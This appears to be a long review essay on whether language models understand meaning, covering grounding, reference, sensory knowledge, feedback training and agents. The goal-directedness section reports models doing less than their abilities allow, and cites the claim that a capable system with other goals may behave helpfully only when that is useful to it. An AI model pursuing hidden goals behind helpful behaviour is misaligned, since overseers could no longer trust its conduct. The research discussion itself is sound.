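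The octopus's replies work at first because most of the messages are small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus does not know what rope or a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied with this reply because she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear chases A, who has only some sticks. She asks B how to make a weapon out of them, but the octopus has no useful answer.

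Searle assumed the room's answers were perfect but denied that they showed understanding. Bender and Koller add the premise that nobody could learn from expressions alone which communicative intents they convey. They also predict that a learner without this knowledge will eventually give answers that reveal the gap. These additions make their argument easier to test than Searle's.

The prediction has not held up. By 2023, models that had read only text could give sensible advice about bears and suggest improvements to a catapult. Defending the story on the grounds that the octopus had only two people's messages, whereas the models had read survival guides, would imply that the octopus had just read too little. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) understand Bender and Koller to mean that no amount of skill at predicting words would make up for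 the lack of reference, the connection between a word and what it stands for.

Bender (2025) keeps the premise that an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. She can say that good advice about bears is itself a pattern in form, so such advice cannot refute her. This brings her closer to Searle, but she can no longer use the advice as a test of understanding. Researchers were already divided in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of respondents to a survey of the field that year agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

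In 2023 Bender published another thought experiment, this time with a human learner. You know no Thai, and you are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time. Someone has removed every book that contains pictures or writing in another language. Bender argues that you could learn which shapes tend to follow which, and perhaps write plausible Thai, but that you could not work out what any of it meant without a clue from outside the texts.

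The library thought experiment adds the premise that even someone who knows a great deal about the world can't connect that knowledge to a text by studying the text alone. The visitor to the library knows about ropes, bears and restaurants, so the argument avoids the possible objection that the octopus fails only because it knows nothing about life on land.

This premise seems too strong. A patient visitor might notice seven words that appear in the same places and follow each other in a fixed order, and guess that they are the days of the week. Programs can do something similar on a large scale. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 in which a program matched the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without being given any pairs of corresponding words.

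The visitor's guess helps her only because she already knows what a week is. A model that matches Thai to English has learned its English from text too, so it is much like an operator with a Chinese-to-Korean dictionary who knows neither language. The library example is therefore better evidence about learning a first language than about learning a second. Harnad drew the same distinction in 1990 with his own dictionary example.

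### What you know about postage stamps

Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, object that Bender and Koller assumed that meaning requires reference without showing it. Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents. You have never thought about most of these, so your grasp of the term can't consist in knowing everything it refers to. Instead, you know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people realised without being taught that they could buy stamps with one.

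On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. That would explain how we can understand "aphid-sized accordion" though no such thing exists, and how students can reason with *f* = *ma* though they can say little about what force and mass ultimately are.

Text could reveal the relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one would sit.

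Piantadosi and Hill seem right that meaning involves more than reference. Their examples are less convincing as evidence that a speaker could do without reference altogether, because people who understand "aphid-sized accordion" have usually come across insects and musical instruments, just as the girl in Harnad's example had come across horses and stripes before she learned "zebra". Piantadosi and Hill do treat reference as one part of a word's role, though an optional one, and they accept that the octopus is missing some of what "coconut" means, such as what coconuts look like.

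*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a difficulty for theories that explain a word's meaning by the inferences it allows. Even these theories need some interaction with the world. For example, seeing a cat should lead someone to say "this is a cat", and hearing that there is a cat in the kitchen may lead them to go and look.

The relations between symbols may not be enough to determine what the symbols refer to. If an underground map had numbers in place of names, you could probably match every number to a station by comparing the map with the city, because only one station has four lines and only one branch has two stops. But the map would also fit an electronic circuit with exactly the same layout. The relations may be enough to identify each station once we know that the map is of the city, but they don't establish that it is a map of a city.

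Someone could reply that human language is so rich that only our world matches its pattern. That may be true, but it explains only which world the words fit, and Searle would still ask what makes them mean anything to the model. Like Rapaport's theory, conceptual role theory answers him only when combined with the systems reply, because the operator could copy all the relations between the words without learning what the words mean.

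### A bridge inside the model

If concepts depend on relations between internal states, it makes sense to look for those states, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review what researchers have found in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects things through facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It reaches the third and highest level if it replaces a collection of facts with a principle that explains them.

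The best example of a concept in a language model comes from a 2024 study by Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature, a direction in the space of the model's vectors, that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, so it was not a general feature for bridges or landmarks.

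They then fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum. Before this change, when asked about its physical form, the model said it was an artificial intelligence and had none. Afterwards it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore helps cause what the model writes about the bridge.

Principles can also appear during training. In what researchers call grokking, a small network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then suddenly starts solving new ones. Its internal workings usually become simpler as this happens. Beckmann and Queloz think some cruder mechanisms remain alongside such principled ones. A model may use a general principle for one part of a task and a shallow word association for another, which is one reason why a model's good answers are an unreliable guide to how it produced them.

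These findings are good evidence against the idea that a language model only looks up phrases or counts which words occur together. They are weaker evidence than they may seem about what a model can learn in isolation from the world, because Claude 3 Sonnet took in images as well as text and so had some contact with what the bridge looks like. They also do not refute Searle's argument, since the operator could multiply the right numbers by ten and produce the sentence about being a bridge without ever having heard of San Francisco. If understanding is a grasp of connections, as Beckmann and Queloz assume, whether the model understands depends on whether the feature amounts to grasping a connection or is only a connection itself.

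### Can a model refer to Peano?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may be about things even if the model has no beliefs about them and no experience of them.

Suppose Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's text is still about Peano, which is why it is false. If some ants happened to form the same sentence in sand, their pattern would not be about anyone, like the track of Putnam's ant. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

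A model that has read the same sentence has received the same name with the same history. On this view, Bender and Koller were wrong to treat text as form alone, because its words already had a history of use. It doesn't matter that the model can't trace that history, since Luke can't either.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's ability to refer depends on its belonging to the linguistic community, and they leave open whether it does. A speaker may also need to intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children who have never thought about reference use names successfully. But they accept that a model might lack even a minimal intention, for instance if intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

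They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brain. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he can refer to Peano, and that seems right. But Izzy has a human brain and evidently wants to leave, so our confidence that he can refer may come from those facts rather than from the history of his words.

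The argument about Luke is convincing as a claim about words. If someone photocopies his message, the name on the copy still refers to Peano, though nobody would say that the photocopier does. Mandelkern and Linzen make the same distinction and say they are asking whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. Their argument weakens the isolation objection in one respect, because it shows that a model's sentences can be about hamburgers although no hamburger has ever affected the model directly. Searle could accept this, because he never denied that the slips in his room were meaningful Chinese.

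In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks a chain of use explains too little. It may connect the word "Paris" to a city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or brings up the right facts about each. Rhee, a physicist, proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. In Rhee's account, a model gets a numerical version of the profiles from what people have written, so it can have a form of reference derived from ours.

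Rhee argues that we can't inspect other people's private thoughts, so we have to judge what they refer to from how they use words, answer questions and respond to correction. This describes well how we find out what someone is talking about, but it doesn't show that talking about Paris is just a matter of behaving that way. If it were, it would be hard to see why a model that behaved that way as well as a person does would have only derivative reference.

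*The Vector Grounding Problem* proposes conditions under which a model's internal states would refer to things in the world. As Rhee describes it, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the job of doing so. Beckmann and Queloz add that training is a kind of selection, so a model's states could have such jobs and could fail at them.

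This is close to Dretske's theory, and it faces the problem that Stich raised about his rat. Training kept whatever helped the model predict the next word, so the bridge feature's function may be to indicate the bridge, or only to indicate that certain words are likely to follow. The hen's success depended on the grain itself, but the bridge affects the model's success only through what someone wrote about it. If a newspaper misreports the bridge's length, training on that report rewards the model for predicting the wrong figure.

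Luciano Floridi, who set the strict condition for grounding with Taddeo in 2005, now argues that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) compares two ways a person can answer a question, by consulting reliable writing and interpreting it or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. The model has no equivalent of people's direct experience of the world and depends on writing by people who had that experience.

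They count an answer as sound if everything a user would take it to say is something that a well-informed person could have got from reliable sources. For a question *h*:

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Suppose the sources support the claims that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and that it is orange. The answer "It opened in 1937" is sound because its only claim is supported. "It opened in 1937 and is blue" is not sound, because the sources do not support the second part. An unsupported guess counts as a failure even if it is true.

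"Going around the problem" seems a fair description of how models come to give useful answers. But in this scheme the user always interprets the output, so it can't show whether the model's own states mean anything. Luke also relies on what other people have written about Peano, as we do with Napoleon. Unlike the model, though, he has had direct contact with other things. Chalmers asks whether thought requires such contact.

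### Thinking without senses

The isolation objection to language models is that they can't think because they have no senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that they have no senses, but denies that thought requires them.

Chalmers points to a long tradition of imagining minds without senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense or picture anything. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

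Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of something, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason against it. He then looks for reasons and finds none good enough. Putnam's case of Twin Earth may show that thinking about water requires a link to water, but it gives us no reason to believe that the same is true of the number two. Scientists might discover that all human thought depends on the senses, but Chalmers replies that this would not rule out a quite different kind of thinker.

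Chalmers believes that a pure thinker could have concepts from logic, mathematics and metaphysics, and could wonder whether something outside it caused its thoughts. It couldn't have a full concept of red, and probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water. If it could also send and receive text, it could learn the name "Obama" from other people, as most of us did, and so think about him. It would then be like Mary, the scientist in the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room.

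Chalmers takes a different view of isolation from Sloman and Croucher, who thought that someone who had never interacted with the world could not think about Paris. He counts text as interaction, a possibility they did not discuss. He concludes only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent a language model from thinking, and leaves open whether any model does.

The argument succeeds against the claim that isolation rules out thought by definition. It is less persuasive as evidence about what is possible, because many people can just as easily conceive of a machine that proves theorems without thinking. Chalmers also accepts that a person who never had any senses would very probably never become able to think. And "hamburger" is much more like "red" than like "two", since much of what we know about hamburgers is how they taste, smell and feel. So isolation may still explain why something could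 talk about hamburgers but only partly understand the word, even if it does not explain a complete lack of understanding.

Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, but not every defender of language models relies on consciousness. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) holds that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on felt experience, and that a machine could do both without having any. Searle would have rejected this view without needing to examine any model.

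### How much of colour and smell is in the text?

Researchers have tested how much a model can learn about the senses from text alone. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colours in a standard colour space, where colours that look alike lie close together, with the distances between text-trained models' vectors for colour words. If "orange" is closer to "red" than to "green" in both, the model has learned part of the structure of colour vision. They found that the two sets of distances corresponded to a significant extent.

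Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then tried to connect the structure to something outside ordinary text. They gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, or direction words with positions on a grid, and asked about new ones. The largest model could often extend the pattern, for example by working out which way was south after being shown which way was north. It could sometimes do this even after the researchers rotated the whole grid, so it wasn't only repeating associations from its training.

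Later work supports the same conclusion. Chalmers reports studies by Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text about colours or directions arranged them in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images. He also notes that adding images to OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, hardly improved its scores on text-only exams.

These results support Piantadosi and Hill, because text seems to contain many of the relations between colours. They also suggest that connecting those relations to the world might take very little, much as a few station names would make sense of the numbered map. But the colour codes and grids were still symbols. Patel and Pavlick connected words to numbers, and only people could see the connection between those numbers and anything red.

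In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts, using about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had rated on 18 features. Seven of these features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, are not tied to a particular sense. Six measure how much people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it by acting with the hands, legs, head, mouth or torso. A typical question is how much one experiences "flower" by smelling.

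The researchers put the same questions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times. Xu and colleagues then compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

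| Model | Learned from | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models matched people on 6 of 14 comparisons for general features, and on none of 22 for features related to the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also compared average ratings for all the words, and GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad a thing is correlated closely with people's (0.90). The gap between general and sensory features remained when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

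It is harder to tell how much the images helped. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but the two models also differed in other ways, and Gemini had learned from images without matching people on any of the senses. The newer models improved most on features closely related to vision, which is better evidence that the images helped. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM.

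The results for movement could mean that some knowledge comes only from having a body. Xu and colleagues also offer a more ordinary explanation, that people seldom write about what their bodies are doing. For example, hardly anyone mentions using their torso to sit down. If that is the reason, more detailed text would close the gap, even for models without bodies.

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) studies further training as a way to narrow the same gap. If further training on words and ratings can narrow it, then symbols can convey some of the missing knowledge, because this training does not give a model sense organs.

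### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth have no contact with colour, though they have contact with most other things. The philosopher John Locke thought that they could learn that marigolds are yellow but could not understand colour. According to *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* in The American Scholar, Gloria Marmor of Princeton gave participants 36 cards in 1978, each naming two colours, and had them rank the pairs by similarity. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts. Abdou and colleagues found the same kind of structure in text-trained models.

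Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested understanding more directly in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021; abstract in Neuroscience News, *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour, and also two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose. They made similar judgements about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, says that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

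Blind people can acquire even associations that seem to need eyesight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

Locke therefore seems to have been partly wrong, since someone can understand a good deal about colour without having seen any. This counts against the claim that each word requires contact with what it names, but it does not show that someone could learn every word without such contact. Unlike a text-only model, the blind participants could touch a banana, knew what it was to perceive something, and had spent their lives among people who used colour words when asking them for things.

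Studies of blind people also affect how we should read the models' poor results on questions about the senses. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, blind participants did not use colour to group fruit and vegetables, though most could name the colours. We would still say that these people know what "bear" and "carrot" mean. A speaker who scores poorly on a sensory question may therefore be missing something about the thing and still understand the word.

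## Models that act, receive feedback and pursue tasks, 2021 to 2026

A model that has only learned to continue text lacks nearly everything that critics found missing in Searle's room. Engineers have added much of what was missing, mainly to make the models more useful. They correct models when they answer badly, set them tasks, let them operate other software and let some of them control robots. We can therefore ask what feedback, goals and contact with the world add in real systems.

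### Ratings and results

Once a model can predict text, engineers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They then start correcting its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

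P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user asks how hot the inside of a beef hamburger should get. Answer A is 71 degrees and answer B is 45. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, it predicts that a rater will prefer A about 82 per cent of the time. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for writing too differently from before.

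Another kind of training scores the results of a model's attempts at a task. For example, the model writes a program, and a computer tests whether it works. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each pass 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Once someone has written the tests, nobody needs to read the programs to score them.

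Both methods answer the simplest version of the feedback objection, because the results of the model's answers change the rules that produce later ones. But most of these changes happen before the public uses the model. If a customer later complains about an answer, the weights normally stay the same, and the complaint becomes part of the text that the model continues.

*Agentic Large Language Models* defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. An agent built on a language model has a "harness", ordinary computer code that passes the model's commands to other software, returns the results and repeats this until the task is finished. Adding a harness is much like giving Searle's operator a notebook and a telephone. If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and can try something else.

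### From a rating to a reference

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such training can make a model's internal states refer to things in the world. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. Combining ideas from Dretske and Millikan, they argue that to refer to something, a state must carry information about it, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

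They think the requirement about information is easy to meet. People write about the world, so their text contains information about it. A model is connected to enriched uranium only through what people have written, but so are most people, and we still accept that they can think about it.

The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that training on ratings adds another standard. If raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help the model give them, because those states carry information about how things are. The states then fail at their function when an answer is false, even if it reads well. A model that often makes things up could still have states with this function.

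More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers found directions in its internal vectors that indicated whether each square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they altered the vectors as if one piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which showed that it used this information to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a game is an unusually easy case, because its rules determine exactly which moves can follow.

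The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. Many simple animals have internal states that are about something, though they do nothing impressive. This reply seems right, but it also means a model's fluency isn't evidence for their view.

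*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* presents a more serious objection, that training on ratings directs a model's states towards what people believe. Suppose all the raters wrongly think that 60 degrees is hot enough for a hamburger. Training will then favour whatever leads the model to say 60. If the raters are right, states that track the temperature and states that track the raters' opinion of it will do equally well. Training would distinguish them only if the raters checked some answers against something other than their opinions, such as laboratory results. The argument for reference is stronger when a computer tests a program, because the result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But even if this makes some of the model's states about programs, it doesn't follow that its other states are about things like hamburgers.

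Selection may also be too easy to achieve. A reader named Wojciech Kryszak responded to the two philosophers' Brains Blog post about their paper by pointing out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until the controllers guide a machine successfully. A controller that keeps an oven at the right temperature would seem to meet both requirements. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they say in the post that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. In the paper they compare such states to the edge-detecting neurons in the visual part of the brain, which represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

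*Meaning and understanding in large language models* therefore asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer, if this isn't evidence of understanding. We gain a reply to the isolation objection, at least where it says that the model's words can only borrow their reference from readers, but not to Searle's question about understanding. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues, conversely, that a system might understand without having states directed at the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

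### The prize and the frog

A model that learns to act only by reading what people have done can go wrong, so ratings or tests may still be needed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds for each arrangement. In the training records, an expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the box with the prize, but the records don't include what the expert was told.

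A model that learns from these records can predict them very well. It gives each box a probability of one half until the expert opens one. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, as its probabilities recommend, and lands on box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been equally certain of box 2 if it had picked that. But a random choice is just as likely wherever the prize is:

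P(prize in 1 | model opens 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model's choice didn't depend on that knowledge and so shouldn't count as evidence. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of counting it a self-delusion. They mention that the brain may avoid a similar mistake by sending a copy of each muscle command to the senses, which could be why people can't tickle themselves.

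Opening the box would soon correct the mistake, but feedback doesn't always correct it so easily. Ortega and colleagues also describe a model that plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. In the records, an expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if it treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice counts for machine 3 more than the loss counts against it, and the probability rises to 0.33. The model is then more likely to play machine 3 again, and it will treat that choice as further evidence. Ortega and colleagues print three twenty-round runs in which the model makes this mistake. It settles on the best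 machine in one run and mostly plays a worse one in the other two. When the model learns only from the payouts, it ends up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

They imagine the same thing happening to an assistant in a fast-food restaurant. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and a customer replies that the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its first answer is part of the text it is continuing, and it treats that answer as if someone who had seen the menu had written it.

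One remedy is to let the model choose, have an expert say what he would have done in its place, and train the model on his answer. This requires an expert to be present while the model learns. Ortega and colleagues argue that records alone, even unlimited ones, aren't enough in general, because they leave out what the experts knew. This is a narrower and more exact version of the feedback objection. It shows that reading about actions can mislead a system that then has to act, but only when the actions depended on something the records omit.

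### Learning to experiment from records

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a system can learn about acting from records alone. The agent was given five quantities, A to E, some of which affected others, and the links between them changed every time. It could set one quantity at a time, five times in all, and watch what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible.

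During training, the agent only imitated records of an expert, and its own actions had no effect. The variable D never affected the variable E in these records, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in cases where D was the main influence on E. The agent carried out its experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn nearly the maximum reward. It also matched the expert's choices more closely than simple rules did, such as repeating the action that had produced the largest E so far.

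This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues. The expert in the prize example used information that wasn't recorded, but the expert in these records had to find the links by experiment, so the records contained everything that its later choices depended on.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change one feature of an object, choose an object and see what happened. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve the new case only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that text is full of such material, since people write up their experiments and explain how they fixed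 things. These accounts still record the results of interventions, even though the model only reads them.

The kittens that rode in the gondola saw what the walking kittens saw but didn't learn to guide their paws by it. Lampinen's agent also didn't choose its own actions during training, but it did learn to act. One difference is that it had records of somebody else's actions and their results, whereas the passenger kittens may have had little idea how the other kitten's steps were moving the stripes. The agent's world also had only five quantities. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning is often much more effective, and that their agent still had to intervene when it was tested.

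A woman listening to the radio receives no correction, so if correction matters to her understanding, it is because of how she once learned the language. Lampinen's agent, by contrast, learned without feedback and needed it only later. Anyone who says that understanding requires feedback must explain why a system that can use feedback so well should also have needed it in training.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, accept that brains and generative AI both build models of where their input comes from. But a living creature must also use its model to control what it senses next, and its life may depend on this. It constantly tests the model by acting, and they argue that this testing is essential for genuine understanding to develop. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, similarly thought that language models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects,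 but otherwise fitted the same theory of the mind, and expected that the loop might close.

The feedback gap has largely closed for agents that write and run programs. Such an agent predicts that a change will fix an error, makes the change and finds out within seconds whether it worked. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that the agent's predictions still aren't about its own body and that its life doesn't depend on them. That is true, but it changes the argument from one about feedback to one about needs.

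### Do the models try?

The agents also have tasks, which raises the question of whether they pursue them in any serious sense. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. They measure it by comparing what the model achieves with what it could have achieved:

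goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10 per cent. The researchers test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only task, then calculate how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights as accurately while building. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, towers built with that accuracy would average 17, and the model's towers averaged 16.4, its score would be 1.4 divided by 2, or 0.7.

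Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. In another test, a tower collapsed partway through, and the models that had scored higher tended to be more persistent in rebuilding it.

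The researchers also told one model in its instructions either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it still didn't come close to what it was capable of.

The scores don't show whether a model did less than it could because it had a competing goal or because its training had favoured short answers, so they don't justify calling the models lazy. Everitt and colleagues mention the second possibility, and they tested only goals that they had written into the prompt. The models are also old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

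A perfect score wouldn't answer the goals objection either. A chess program that always plays as well as its search allows would get one, and so might a good thermostat. A low score wouldn't show that something has no goals, since a bored translator who does careless work may still have many. The test measures how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal, but defenders of the goals objection want to know whether the goal is the system's own.

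*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, because a system with different goals may behave helpfully when that is useful to it. The paper therefore examines the models' internals as well as their behaviour. An internal state that represented a goal and guided an agent's actions across many situations would be better evidence than a tall tower. Searle could still ask what made that state a want, and Froese and Ziemke would say that calling it one would change nothing.

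The goals also still come from people. Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that even agents designed to learn from their own experience depend on people to engineer their rewards. Dennett would say that the goals can still become the agent's own, since natural selection gave us ours.

### What a capable agent must know

Jonathan Richens and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a good deal about how its surroundings work. They assume that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent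 always has at least two actions available.

A goal of depth *n* is a goal that takes up to *n* steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent doesn't need to be perfect. For every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another. The estimate P̂ will satisfy

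|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a button delivers a hamburger 70 per cent of the time. An agent must bet either that at most 100 of the next 200 presses will deliver a hamburger or that more than 100 will, and its first action shows which bet it is taking. A capable agent will bet on more than 100. If the threshold is raised to 110, then 120 and so on, the agent will switch to the other bet somewhere around 140. Dividing 140 by 200 gives the 70 per cent. With *n* at 201 and δ at 0.2, the estimate will be off by at most about 0.05. This bound becomes tighter as the goals get longer or the agent gets better. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about its next step need not contain this information.

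This counts against the idea that a system could handle every long task in some setting while knowing nothing about the effects of its actions. But no one has shown that a language model meets the conditions, which require competence at every goal up to a given depth. A real agent that is excellent at fixing programs may still do very badly on an unusual combination of goals that nobody has given it.

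The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent understands anything. An observer could extract the probabilities from the agent's choices even if the agent didn't store them as a model that it consults. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and state would satisfy the theorem. Searle's operator could follow such a table, and an observer outside could learn from his choices how often the button works, even if the operator had never heard of the button. But the observer would have to know which symbol stands for the button and which for the hamburger, just as someone with a numbered underground map has to know which city it shows.

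### A robot that makes coffee

Contact with the world is easier to add to a model than feedback or goals, and easier to overrate. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot from 2022 in which a language model broke instructions into simple steps and a separate system carried them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the steps worked, so they conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. They reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, because its training rewarded only matching.

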